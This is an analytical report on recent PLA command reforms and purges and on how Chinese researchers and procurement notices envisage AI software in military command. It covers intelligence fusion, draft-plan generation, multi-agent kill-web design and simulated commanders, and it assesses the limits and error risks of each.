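The PLA has not explained the decision to dissolve the Strategic Support Force. The analysts John Costello and Joe McReynolds, whose arguments Wuthnow discusses, suggested that the force may have been an incubator for the space and cyber forces, which no longer needed it. They also thought corruption might have hastened its end, since Li Shangfu, one of its former deputy commanders, had lost his post as defense minister in 2023, and its last commander had disappeared from public view for a time.

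Wuthnow doubts both explanations. He knows of no other case in which the PLA set up a major headquarters as a temporary arrangement, and the logistics force, founded in 2016, never needed a parent organization. Li committed his offenses in a different job, and the missing commander reappeared without facing charges. The Rocket Force had a far worse corruption problem but was not disbanded.

Wuthnow himself thinks the headquarters had become a nuisance. The space and cyber units kept doing the same work in the same places, with little coordination from above, and the extra layer made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. The headquarters may also have failed to pass on important information about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Darbey (2024), in *China's Informationised Combat Capabilities*, a commentary for an Indian defense institute, likewise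 argues that the headquarters stood between the CMC and units the CMC needed for decisions.

This explanation fits the reform, which removed the headquarters but left its units largely intact. But the incubator theory would predict the same result, so the main evidence against it is the comparison with the logistics force. No insider has confirmed either explanation.

Removing a layer gave the CMC more to supervise. Xi spends most of his time on matters other than the military, and even before the latest purges the CMC had no other members with a background in high technology. Wuthnow expected the Joint Staff Department and the CMC's command center to do most of the work of matching national forces to the theaters' needs. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the purges have since reached the head of the Joint Staff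 Department and four of his deputies, along with two leaders of the command center.

### What the Information Support Force does

At the founding ceremony, Xi told the new force to keep information networks open and to combine and protect information resources. Outside analysts think it runs the military networks, defends them against cyberattack and allocates radio frequencies. It probably also supplies maps, weather data and navigation support. The United States divides the network work between the Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages military networks, and US Cyber Command, which helps defend them.

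Sources disagree about exactly what the Information Support Force does. Darbey writes that it also conducts electronic warfare, while Wuthnow gives that task to the Cyberspace Force. Wuthnow is more likely to be right, because the electronic warfare units of the old Strategic Support Force belonged to its cyber branch. It is also unconfirmed who controls the communications satellites.

The force's first priority is the same as the ICP's in 2003. A PLA senior colonel quoted by Wuthnow hoped the force would finally deal with incompatible software and hardware and poor information sharing between units. The force is also supposed to speed up decisions. Wuthnow infers that this would logically include AI tools for commanders, but he does not report that the force has fielded any.

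Its work on the network already involves a good deal of automation. *在数智云端“铺路架桥”* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026), another PLA Daily report, describes a night exercise in the Karakoram mountains, near the Indian border. In a distant duty hall, an alarm showed that an important user had lost its main link and was about to lose the backup. The engineer on watch, Ji Minghui, ordered a new link around the damaged area. Software then planned the route, assigned the circuits and configured the data without the troops noticing.

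In this reference's terms, the software had permission to task, since it changed the network itself. Its discretion was narrower, because a person first decided that a new link was needed and which area the link should avoid. The article does not establish whether the software uses AI in any modern sense, and a conventional route-planning program could do the same work.

Ji's job had changed too. Years earlier he had looked after a single station from an equipment room, with no idea what was happening elsewhere on the line. After he moved to the duty hall, a link failed more than a hundred kilometers away, and he telephoned every station to tell it to check itself. The soldiers at one station asked whether the center should direct the search instead, since it could see the whole line. That was a sound technical reason to move decisions about network repair upward, but being able to see every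 cable doesn't tell the center's staff how a ship's captain should fight.

The force's first commander was Bi Yi. Its first political commissar was Li Wei, the officer who shares command and answers for the unit's loyalty to the party. Both came from the Strategic Support Force. Xi visited the force in December 2024 and called for "leapfrog development" of the military's network information systems. In February 2026 Lin and colleagues found that the commander was still in place but that the commissar had probably been purged. Two days after their report appeared, China's legislature removed Li as a delegate, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026). That August, Channel NewsAsia's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many senior posts across the PLA.

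The purges do not seem to have interrupted routine operations. They may affect the cloud platform more, because sometimes only a senior officer whose job seems secure can persuade a reluctant unit to give up control of its data.

### An illustration: one ship, four organizations

Suppose a foreign destroyer approaches Taiwan from the east and a Chinese satellite photographs it. The organizations in this example come from outside assessments, but the sequence and the access rights are assumptions, because the PLA does not publish its rules. Hsu's survey of the joint operations centers did find, though, that access to the command software differs from seat to seat.

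The satellite belongs to the Aerospace Force, and instructions to it very likely pass through the satellite control center in Xi'an. If the satellite is out of sight of China, a relay satellite passes the picture to the ground. Analysts there find a ship in the picture and create a *contact*, a record with a position, a time and a probable type. They mark it as "probably a destroyer".

The record then travels over the fiber network to the Eastern Theater's joint operations center in Nanjing. The Information Support Force operates the network, so its staff can choose the route and decide which messages go first. They can do this without reading the contact.

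In Nanjing, intelligence officers compare the contact with other reports. A navy radar has found a ship nearby, and an aircraft has picked up a radio signal that matches a destroyer. The officers combine the three reports, change "probably" to "confirmed" and put the ship on the shared situation map. The commander can now ask for more pictures, send a ship to follow it or name it as a target.

If he names it as a target, the contact goes to the missile subcenter and from there to a brigade. The brigade adds firing data such as the launch site and flight time but does not change the ship's identification. This assumes the theater controls the brigade. For longer-range missiles such as the DF-21D, which the CMC probably keeps under its own control, the theater would have to send the contact to Beijing and request a strike.

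| Step | Can read the contact | Can change it | Can forward it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite analysts | Analysts and their superiors | Analysts, who set position and probable type | Their duty officer, to the theater |
| Network | Operators see only the address and priority | Nobody | Operators, who choose route and order |
| Theater center | Intelligence, navy, air and missile seats | Intelligence officers, who confirm or correct the identity | The commander, as a target |
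| Missile unit | Subcenter and brigade command post | Nobody; the brigade adds firing data separately | The subcenter, to the brigade |

Two hypothetical programs could be added to the chain. The first runs in a navy application and guesses a ship's type from its radar echo. It can read the navy's radar data and write a suggestion into the navy's record. If it mistakes the destroyer for a tanker, the theater's officers receive a navy report that contradicts the satellite picture and the radio signal, so they can see that something is wrong and investigate.

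The second program is in the shared foundation. It decides whether reports from different services describe the same ship and, if so, merges them into one record. To do this, it must read everyone's reports and change what everyone sees. If there really is a tanker two miles from the destroyer and the program merges the two, every headquarters sees one ship on its map instead of two. Nobody sees a contradiction, because the program removed it before a person looked.

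Suppose, for illustration, that the navy program handles 2,000 reports, the foundation program handles 20,000, and each gets one report in a thousand wrong. The navy program would make 2 mistakes, which other services' reports might expose, while the foundation program would make 20, which would spread to every application that uses its records. One officer checking the foundation program's reports at five seconds each would need about 28 hours, so the program would have to work largely without approval.

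Neither program can order anyone to fire. The foundation program's authority comes from its reach and the discretion its users have to give it because there is so much data. An officer can separate the two ships again only if the foundation program has kept the original reports.

Other functions of a shared foundation raise similar issues. A program that sets message priorities could delay the satellite report by ten minutes without changing its text. A program that manages access could hide the contact from the officer in the missile seat, who would have no way of knowing it existed. A navy application could not delay or hide an air force report.

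Such a program's reach in the real PLA would depend on how units have installed the ICP. If they run different versions, the merging program works only where someone has added it, and a mistake in one headquarters may not appear in the next. The cloud platform would weaken that protection, since one update could reach every unit that had handed over its data.

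## How centralized PLA command is

Analysts who call PLA command "centralized" may mean that senior headquarters keep the right to decide, that they have the fullest view of events, or that they direct how units carry out orders. A shared network can show a headquarters in Nanjing what a destroyer captain sees without determining which of them makes the decisions. The evidence that decisions are centralized is strong at the very top of the PLA and weaker at lower levels.

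### Deciding, seeing and directing

Suppose a destroyer is blockading a port and a tanker ignores its warnings. Someone has to decide whether to fire a warning shot, someone has to know where the tanker is, and someone has to choose the destroyer's course and which gun to use.

A navy could centralize decisions without centralizing information or execution. For example, it could let only the theater commander decide whether to fire. He would know only what the ship's captain told him by radio, and once he approved the shot, the captain would handle the rest.

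Another navy could send the destroyer's radar and camera pictures to headquarters but still let the captain decide, with the staff watching and not interfering. In a third navy, headquarters might let the captain decide whether to board the tanker but then direct the boarding, with a staff officer watching the video and telling the boarding party which ladder to climb.

The differences matter for AI because each command arrangement suits different software. A program that merges radar reports for a distant headquarters is useful even if that headquarters decides very little, while a program that recommends targets is most useful to whoever has the authority to choose them.

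### The chairman and his generals

Under the *chairman responsibility system*, the chairman of the CMC has the final say on all major military decisions. *The Danger in the Middle* (Wuthnow 2026) traces the rule to China's 1982 constitution and says Xi's predecessors largely ignored it. Under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, a uniformed vice chairman made most of the important decisions, and generals had a strong say in promotions and weapons purchases. According to Wirth, Hu once ordered the general in charge of military discipline to open investigations, and the general refused.

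Xi enforced the rule, and in 2017 the party wrote it into its constitution. The CMC's General Office checks whether officers follow his directives, and the heads of the military's discipline, legal and audit bodies report to that office.

This is the clearest evidence of centralization, but it concerns Xi's relationship with his generals. It shows who would prevail if the chairman and a vice chairman disagreed about a campaign, but not whether a captain needs permission to fire a warning shot. A chairman with complete authority over his generals could still order them to delegate.

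Xi's authority over the PLA is more complete than his knowledge of it. Wirth writes that the military controls information about the condition of its troops, the progress of operations and the use of intelligence. As the only civilian on the CMC, Xi has had to rely heavily on his vice chairmen, and Wirth concludes that civilian influence over the military has weakened even as power has concentrated in Xi's hands. Wuthnow sees the same problem in how Xi lets the PLA police itself, with auditors, inspectors and commissars who all belong to the military, whereas Stalin used outside security agents to purge the Red Army. Better networks could show Xi where every ship is, but location data would not reveal falsified training records.

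### Commissars and party committees

A unit's *political commissar* has the same grade as its military commander and belongs to the political work system, which manages promotions, performance reviews, ideological training and troop welfare. Each unit also has a *party committee* that makes the important decisions collectively. According to Wirth, these include operational decisions even in combat, and he finds it unclear how this can work at the speed of modern war.

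Collective decisions are slow but not necessarily centralized. If a brigade's committee agrees on a new route, the brigade has made the decision itself. The system may still push some decisions upward. The commissar's superiors also influence careers, so a commander who wants to take a risk that his commissar opposes has good reason to get approval from above first.

Western analysts disagree about how much the dual structure would hurt the PLA in a war. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) warn in *Peace Disease*, a report for the Washington research organization CSIS, that it could cause disagreement and confusion during combat, slow the PLA's responses and reduce initiative. They acknowledge that party leaders see it as a strength because it reinforces party control.

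*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026), an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, is more favorable to pairing commanders with political officers. PLA rules give the two leaders separate responsibilities, and PLA writers value having a second leader in place if the first is killed. On submarines, political officers must meet the same military qualifications as other officers. In the army, company commanders and their political officers often swap jobs during exercises.

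A commissar who can run the ship is a better backup than one who can only do political work, but Tirk calls submarines a unique case and expects the wider improvement to come "eventually". His source for how commanders and commissars divide responsibilities is an American field guide from 2009, before Xi strengthened the party committees, so it is weak evidence of how the two would handle a disagreement today.

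### Why officers ask first

Wirth's main argument that PLA command is centralized is about habit. He says responsibility, and with it the real power to decide, moves up the hierarchy at every level. Superiors discipline their subordinates strictly and expect constant displays of loyalty. An officer has to answer for his own wrong decisions, so asking first is safer, even when the rules would let him act. In the blockade example, the captain might have permission to fire the warning shot and still radio the theater first.

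If Wirth is right, written rules understate how centralized the PLA is. But his evidence is indirect, because his roughly 250 Chinese-language sources on joint exercises are mostly public accounts, not records of who asked whom for permission. He relies partly on wording, interpreting repeated calls in official reports for officers to be "scientific" and to "seek truth from facts" as criticism of passivity, bureaucracy and ideological thinking. He also quotes experts at the PLA's National Defense University who wanted the relationships between levels of command clarified. Officers who are unsure of their authority have another reason to ask for permission.

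Political study is part of the same culture. Wirth cites an estimate that it takes up 20 to 40 percent of an officer's or soldier's working hours, depending on their position. Tirk cautions that a similar, often-quoted figure comes from the initial training of recruits and should not be applied to operational units. He adds that some "political" training now deals with practical failings of command.

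Those failings have a name. The *five incapables* (*wu ge buhui*) are the PLA's own list of what some of its commanders cannot do:

1. judge a situation;
2. understand the directives of higher authorities;
3. make timely and clear operational decisions;
4. assemble and deploy suitable forces;
5. deal with unexpected events.

PLA Daily was discussing remedies in June 2019, and an April 2025 article that Tirk cites shows that the list was still in use.

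Under *mission command*, superiors state the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose how to achieve it, which requires all five abilities. For example, a captain told to keep fuel out of a port must understand why the order matters, recognize when a tanker is drifting toward the harbor with a broken engine, and choose a response that nobody planned. Tirk therefore links the list to an inability to carry out such orders.

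The list implies that senior officers do not trust many of their subordinates' judgment. A theater commander who believes the list has a sensible reason to keep decisions for himself. But its complaint about slow decisions implies that the leadership also wants commanders who can decide. Distrust may be part of the cause of the slow decisions, because officers who always have to ask permission get little practice at deciding.

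It is unknown how common these failings are, because the PLA has published no figures on how many commanders have them or at which ranks. The phrase is also one of several slogans from the same debates, along with the "two inabilities" and the "two big gaps". The phrase is better evidence of what PLA leaders think of their officers than of how those officers would perform.

### What the PLA writes about delegation

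Wirth says that PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, so he sees the habit of passing decisions upward as contradicting it. Because the 2020 joint doctrine is secret, outsiders cannot check how much freedom it gives a brigade commander or which decisions it reserves for the theater command.

Tang's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes two PLA Daily articles, from February 2025 and June 2026, about "battlefield execution" (*zhanchang zhixing*), the ability of front-line commanders to turn a superior's "operational intent" (*zuozhan yitu*) into results. Higher headquarters would set objectives and general requirements, and each unit would choose its own tactics. The articles call for rules that define a commander's "on-the-spot decision-making authority" (*linji chuzhi quanxian*) and the limits within which a unit may act.

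For the destroyer, such a rule might let the captain fire warning shots at a merchant ship but not disable its engines. He could act within that limit without asking, and he would know when he had reached it. Tang describes this as regulated autonomy, confined to particular wartime matters.

Other PLA articles from 2025, on the "center of gravity" of an operation (*zuozhan zhongxin*), put more emphasis on getting approval from above before changing a plan. Tang sees a military that wavers between political control and effectiveness. But the two groups of articles are compatible. A captain could be free to choose his course and warning signals inside his part of the blockade, yet need permission to leave it and chase a tanker. Higher command would still decide the plan but delegate its execution. If both groups reflect policy, the PLA is probably aiming for this arrangement.

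The PLA has not necessarily achieved more delegation. Tang notes that the articles on battlefield execution set out requirements but report no clear progress. The articles do show PLA writers arguing for more delegation in an official newspaper while Xi was tightening political control.

The army's structure also leaves room for delegation. Since 2017 the army has consisted mostly of brigades, whose battalions can operate largely on their own. A standard combined-arms battalion has 700 to 800 soldiers, including infantry, armor, fire support and logistics troops. Its commander therefore doesn't have to request artillery from a higher headquarters every time he needs it, though he may still need permission to use his own.

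Training against an opposing force gives junior commanders some practice in making decisions, because an enemy acting freely upsets the prepared plan. In 2019, for instance, two brigades of the same group army faced each other in a month-long exercise at the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia. Tirk adds that the PLA treats encounters with foreign forces as practice, under the slogan "use the enemy to train the troops" (*na di lian bing*). T2COM G-2 (2026), a US Army intelligence office, credits a decade of training reforms with major improvements in joint operations.

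Wirth is less impressed, because in his sources full-scale exercises mainly improved coordination within single services, and he considers joint training still too limited. It is also rarely clear from the public accounts who made which decision, so a skillful opposing force in an exercise is not evidence that battalion commanders acted without first consulting their brigades.

### The purges of 2025–26

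On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Both were combat veterans, who are now rare in the PLA. Editorials in official newspapers accused them of corruption, undermining the chairman responsibility system, and impeding the PLA's modernization goals for 2027. China's legislature removed both men from their posts on August 28. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that the party expelled them from the party and the military on September 21.

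They were the most senior of a very large group. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays based on a new database, counts 101 senior officers who have been dismissed or gone missing since 2022. In one of the essays, the political scientist Taylor Fravel finds that the purges affected roughly 52 percent of about 176 leading positions. These included every position on the CMC except the chairman's, every position in the next grade, which includes the commanders of the services and theaters, and about 38 percent of positions in the grade below that. The count includes officers who have disappeared from view but whom the party has not publicly accused, so some cases may have other explanations.

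Xi has filled some of the vacancies:

| Post | Who left | What is known about the successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMC vice chairmen (two posts) | He Weidong, Zhang Youxia | Zhang Shengmin holds one post; the other is empty |
| Other CMC members (four posts) | Li Shangfu, Miao Hua, Liu Zhenli; Zhang Shengmin moved up | All four seats are empty |
| Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Liu Zhenli | Vacant in early 2026; no successor publicly identified |
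| Head of military discipline | Zhang Shengmin | Zhang Shuguang, since July 2026 |
| Eastern Theater commander | Lin Xiangyang | Yang Zhibin, since December 2025 |

Zhang Shengmin is a commissar who spent much of his career on discipline. He joined the Politburo, the party's top governing body, in October 2026, as Wu (2026) reported in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*. Zhang Shuguang has a similar background, and AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026) describes him as a veteran anti-corruption officer.

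In September 2026, only six of the 27 posts for full generals and admirals in the PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, had a confirmed occupant, according to *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi’s Military* (Nye and Sun, 2026). Lower-ranking generals were doing about 20 of the other jobs. Observers identified some of the new theater chiefs from their insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (The Star, 2026).

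#### How far down the damage goes

The purges clearly strengthened Xi's authority over the high command, but they also removed the people who would turn his decisions into joint operations. Even if only he is entitled to decide, he may have too few experienced staff to work out the consequences. Wuthnow wrote in February 2026 that the CMC had ceased to function.

Analysts disagree about the effect on ordinary units. Tirk expects trouble in the CMC and the theater commands but little disruption to the fighting ability of the units below them. Nye and Sun think lower ranks are affected too, because officers whose patrons have disappeared wonder whether investigators will come for them next and suffer from "psychological paralysis" to varying degrees. That would reinforce the habit Wirth describes, since frightened officers are even more likely to ask before acting.

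Nye and Sun infer this fear from the scale of the purge and from history, especially Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937–38 and the army's poor performance against Finland soon afterward. They present no testimony from Chinese officers. The June 2026 article on battlefield execution is modest evidence against their view, because it called for more on-the-spot authority five months after the announcement about Zhang and Liu. But officers may be afraid to use the authority the article called for.

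The most concrete evidence comes from exercises around Taiwan, which Bonny Lin compares in the CSIS collection. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises within three or four days of events in Taiwan that Beijing objected to. In 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The Eastern Theater had no commander from March to December 2025. The April event was also simpler. The PLA announced its name only on the second day and called it a drill (*yanlian*) rather than an exercise (*yanxi*), which is the term for larger events that often include an opposing force. The theater's December exercise, a week after Yang became commander, was larger and better planned.

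Lin notes that Beijing may have delayed the 2025 events for political reasons, and four cases are too few to rule that out. If the vacancy caused the delays, that suggests the theater's staff could not easily replace its commander's authority. The delays concern the planning of large operations, so they don't show how much a battalion or a ship may decide on its own.

#### What the new generals may be like

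Wuthnow expects the disruption to pass and the new generation to be more capable. Yang, for example, had been a deputy commander in three theaters. Wuthnow also thinks the new generals will have less power to object if Xi becomes too optimistic about a war. Thomas Christensen, another contributor to the CSIS collection, worries that if Xi removed generals for expressing realistic doubts, their successors have a strong incentive to report only good news to him.

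The former intelligence analyst John Culver thinks political reliability is a central purpose of the current purge. He compares it with the turnover after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, in which some commanders had at first opposed using troops. Over the next three years, the party replaced six of the seven regional commanders and cut the CMC from ten members to four. Culver expects the current purge to reduce readiness for a few years but leave the military more willing to obey in a domestic crisis.

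Fravel's figures suggest that rebuilding could be slow. The officers eligible for the top theater and service posts come from the grade below, which has lost more than a third of its members. Officers usually spend three to five years in a grade before moving up. Xi can shorten that time, but the new commanders would then have less experience with the decisions he might want to delegate to them.

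Together, these accounts describe a leader who has more power to decide and may have a less accurate picture of his own forces. They do not establish that Beijing now directs in detail how orders are carried out.

### What foreign crews can observe

Jones and colleagues published their CSIS report in November 2026, after the purges had emptied most of the CMC. They used documents and interviewed military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. Many interviewees had dealt directly with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land, and most did not want to be named.

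Such people can observe behavior that PLA newspapers would not report. A foreign officer might notice that a Chinese captain takes ten minutes to answer a simple radio call, but he could not tell from his own bridge whether the captain was consulting his commissar, waiting to hear from the theater command or looking for an interpreter. Peacetime encounters can also cause diplomatic incidents, so a navy may control its captains more tightly during them than in a war.

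The report set out to examine the PLA's weaknesses because, in its view, other studies concentrated too much on the PLA's strengths. It says the US military would also face serious challenges in a war against a major power. Its conclusions are mostly about what "could" or "would likely" happen.

Within those limits, the report supports Wirth on several points. Jones and colleagues list mission command among the PLA's likely weaknesses. They expect the permanent joint commands to improve cooperation between the services, but think the PLA still has to change its culture and its approach to command. They also expect problems with *dynamic targeting*, which means quickly finding, attacking and checking targets that were not in the original plan.

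Centralized decisions would probably do the most harm in dynamic targeting. A staff can get approval to attack an airfield days in advance because the airfield won't move. Suppose, for illustration, that a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for only 30 minutes. If finding it and passing on its position takes 10 minutes and the attacking missile flies for 8, there are 12 minutes left for the decision. One headquarters that needs 5 minutes can approve the attack in time. If three headquarters must approve it in turn and each needs 5 minutes, the launcher will have gone before the missile arrives. The same problem arises whenever a target can move before an attack is approved and carried out.

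Headquarters in Nanjing could avoid the delay by approving a type of target in advance, such as any launcher found in a certain area during the next six hours. The missile brigade would then have the kind of on-the-spot authority PLA Daily recommends, but headquarters would still have decided what the brigade may attack.

However, slow targeting alone does not prove that command is too centralized. If the satellite picture arrives 15 minutes late or the brigade's software can't read it, the launcher escapes even when the brigade commander is free to fire. Better networks could solve that problem, but only a change in orders could remove two of the three approvals.

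## What AI does in PLA command systems

Chinese researchers and companies are working on software that would read incoming reports, recommend which brigade should carry out a strike, and send the order to fire. Their progress is hard to establish because most of the public evidence consists of procurement notices, journal papers and company exhibits.

The projects differ in maturity as well as in what the AI is permitted to do. A *concept paper* describes a system that may not exist. A *prototype* runs in a laboratory, usually on data its developers chose. An *exercise* is a harder test because troops and equipment have to work with the software. A system is *fielded* only when units use it in their ordinary work.

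### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The PLA publishes some of its purchasing requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The study covers open tenders, requests for quotations and notices of planned purchases. The PLA aimed many of them at companies that had not worked for it before.

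To find the requests, the researchers searched a larger set of procurement documents for AI keywords and used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify each document as related to AI or not. It also translated the documents and extracted project details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, checked it against the Chinese text, and selected the requests that dealt with command, communications, intelligence or targeting.

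The study's definition of "AI-related" includes data labeling, specialized chips and autonomous vehicles, so not all of the 9,000 requests are for AI command programs. Many notices were vague or combined several tasks, so the study doesn't count requests by task or technique. It can show where requests clustered, but not whether the PLA requested planning software more often than security cameras.

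#### Decision support

Some of the requested tools would help senior leaders follow world events. They would collect news, social media posts and business data, map major events, and predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. One notice was for a program that would record the time, place and circumstances of certain events and forecast how they would develop. At least one tool was meant to help operational-level commanders plan responses to such events.

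Other requests were for programs to be used closer to the battlefield. One would match intelligence from several sources by the target's location, much like the hypothetical program that merged reports about the foreign destroyer. Another would connect reconnaissance units with supporting fire through a "collaborative tactical cloud".

The most ambitious request for control over units was for a system that could direct more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues do not report which decisions a person would approve, but one operator could hardly steer each aircraft individually. At ten seconds per aircraft, instructing 80 of them would take more than 13 minutes, and a drone flying at 100 miles an hour would cover about 22 miles between instructions. The operator would have to give the group a task, such as searching a stretch of sea, and let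 software divide the work.

#### Targeting

The US military divides targeting into six steps: find a target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a time, attack, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and a few damage assessment. At sea, the PLA wanted software to follow ships by combining data from different sensors and to recognize submarines by sound. On land, it wanted programs to spot camouflaged soldiers and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter.

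If these requests are representative, the PLA is mainly buying software that finds and identifies things, while people or older programs choose the weapon. But a program that assigns missiles to targets would be more sensitive than one that cleans up sonar data, so the PLA may buy it through classified contracts.

The wording of the notices adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" (*mubiao jiance*) is also the standard computer-vision term for detecting any object in an image. Probasco and colleagues warn that some space requests using the phrase may concern surveillance, and that "algorithm" in such a notice may mean ordinary orbital mechanics.

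#### Watching people

The collection also includes requests for deepfake generators, cyber defenses and camera systems for military bases. A few may relate to political control of the troops. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and another was for risk scores based on the dangerous websites a person had registered on. It is unclear whether the PLA wanted to watch its own soldiers, civilians or both.

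#### Small budgets and short schedules

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many set a deadline of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely, has low expectations for any single project, and wants to find out quickly what works. It also seems to want commercial technology that its traditional defense companies have struggled to develop. Even so, many notices required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some startups.

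The schedules limit what a supplier can deliver. In six months, a company could adapt an existing language model to one unit's documents, but it could not rebuild the foundation of the integrated command platform, which took six years, or persuade dozens of headquarters to reorganize their databases. Most of these projects would therefore have limited reach at first, and a successful one would need a larger program to spread it.

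Probasco and colleagues think decision-support software is especially important to the PLA because its leaders distrust their officers' judgment, as the "five incapables" suggest. The PLA's requests for such software fit that explanation, but a military with excellent officers and too much data could make the same requests. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have also bought or built decision-support software, including the American Maven system.

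A request shows what some part of the PLA wanted, but not whether a company delivered it, whether it worked or whether it stayed in use. The study covers only public documents. The notices are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual notices because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily check CSET's interpretation.

### From an intelligence report to a draft plan

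Chinese journal papers explain in more detail how a language model might work inside a headquarters. Giving a chatbot access to staff databases is not enough, because reports arrive in different formats and general-purpose models are trained on few military documents.

Some designs use a *data middle platform*, a layer of software between an organization's databases and the programs its staff use. The layer puts data into standard forms once, so many programs can use it. Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba developed the approach for business data. In *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a language model to such a layer for military command.

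Their design has four uses:

1. **Event records.** The model receives reports from several sources and fills in a standard template. A satellite photograph and a radio intercept might become one record of a ship's type, position and time.
2. **Knowledge graphs.** The model extracts facts and the links between them, for example that a destroyer belongs to a certain task group and that the group has a certain home port.
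3. **Draft plans.** The model uses stored knowledge and past cases to write several possible plans in a standard format.
4. **Maps.** The model extracts target positions and unit deployments from text and passes them to software that draws the map.

Only the draft plans are recommendations in the usual sense, but the event records may matter more. An officer knows that a draft plan is a proposal, but if the model invents a ship while filling in a template, the false record looks the same as a genuine one, and the mapping software may treat it as fact.

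Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent facts in event records and plans. They also list redundant or conflicting entries in the knowledge graph, heavy computing demands, and plans that units may have trouble carrying out. But they know of no earlier model in this field that could handle loosely defined decisions, so staff mostly write the plans by hand, which is slow.

Small error rates add up in a long plan. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan contains 300 facts, such as the positions of units and the fuel they have left, and the model gets each fact right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the plan has no errors is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance rises to about 74 percent. An officer who has to check all 300 facts may not save much time by using the model.

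Qiu and colleagues demonstrated the design on one example, a "task platform". They also published a sample exchange in which someone asked the model for the usual steps in reaching a combat decision. It listed analyzing the enemy, judging the situation, making a plan, deciding, and carrying out the decision. This is a reasonable textbook answer, except that carrying out a decision is not a step in reaching it. The exchange shows that the model can repeat doctrine, which is much easier than planning a blockade.

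#### Aiwu, the virtual staff officer

Three of the same researchers had already worked on a more complete system called Aiwu at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, which answers to the CMC but is not part of the PLA. In *“艾武大模型+”*, Cui, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested Aiwu on an imaginary earthquake.

The commander spoke to a computer-animated staff officer and asked for nearby rescue units, a route and a march plan. Speech-recognition software turned the request into text, and a language model extracted the task, people and places. After a person confirmed these details, the system used smaller programs to find the units and calculate the route. The language model then used their results to write the march plan.

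This division of labor reduces the risk of invented facts, because the route comes from a route-planning program and the unit positions from a database. If the model misrecognized a spoken town name, the officer could correct it at the confirmation step, before the other programs planned a march to the wrong place.

Cui and colleagues reported that performance basically met their expectations, but they published no error rate. They had little training data, and its quality was poor. Because military networks are closed to the internet, they chose GLM-6B, a model small enough to run on their own two graphics cards. They warned that leading questions could easily mislead it. Far better models have appeared since, so the test is more useful as a guide to how the parts of such a system fit together than to what one could do in 2026.

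#### Newer models and several agents

More recent work has produced better results on narrow tasks. *A method for constructing a domain-specific large language model*, an undated paper in the *Chinese Journal of Ship Research*, describes a model that reads flight-operations data on an aircraft carrier. The researchers used a larger cloud model to train Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model that can run on local computers. They then gave it a knowledge base, past cases and a procedure for checking its answers against evidence. Its average score rose from 13.3 to 18.4, higher than many cloud models and on par with human experts.

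This model reads and structures information, and its output is meant to feed scheduling software. *Key technologies and prospects of large models for decision support*, a concept paper in the same journal, proposes that a language model draft the schedule itself for moving, fueling and arming aircraft. Conventional software would then check the draft for collisions and broken safety rules and simulate the result, and only schedules that passed would go forward for confirmation. This method suits a carrier deck because a computer can check for collisions much more easily than it can check whether an enemy commander will react as a plan assumes.

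Other designs divide the work among several *agents*, programs that each handle one part of a task and pass the result on. *An Intelligent Design Method of Kill-web* (Qin, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents to design a *kill web*, a network in which different sensors, headquarters and weapons can substitute for one another. The agents extract the main facts from a scenario, fill in missing elements, propose links between sensors and weapons, and estimate how well those links would work.

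Qin and colleagues tested the method on an air and missile defense scenario, and comparative experiments supported it. However, the fourth agent's assessment is not independent, because all the agents use the same language model. An error in the model about a radar's range could affect both the proposal and its assessment.

Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a planning system around DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, that drafts an overall plan, evaluates it and updates the tasks as the battle changes. A memory component stores earlier decisions, so an officer can ask "what about the second brigade?" without explaining the situation again. In their experiments, the model planned well and followed instructions. All these agents recommend plans, and none of the tests involved giving orders to troops.

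### Commanders that exist only in simulation

Chinese researchers have given AI much more authority in wargames. The PLA tests plans for possible wars in computer simulations, but large simulations need someone to make the senior commander's decisions when events depart from the plan. Real commanders are few and busy, so they cannot take part in hundreds of runs.

In *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) designed a program to take the place of human commanders. They based it on research into how experienced people decide under pressure. Such people usually recognize a situation that resembles an earlier one, recall what worked and adapt it, rather than compare every option. The virtual commander likewise searches its memory for a similar case and settles for a satisfactory plan.

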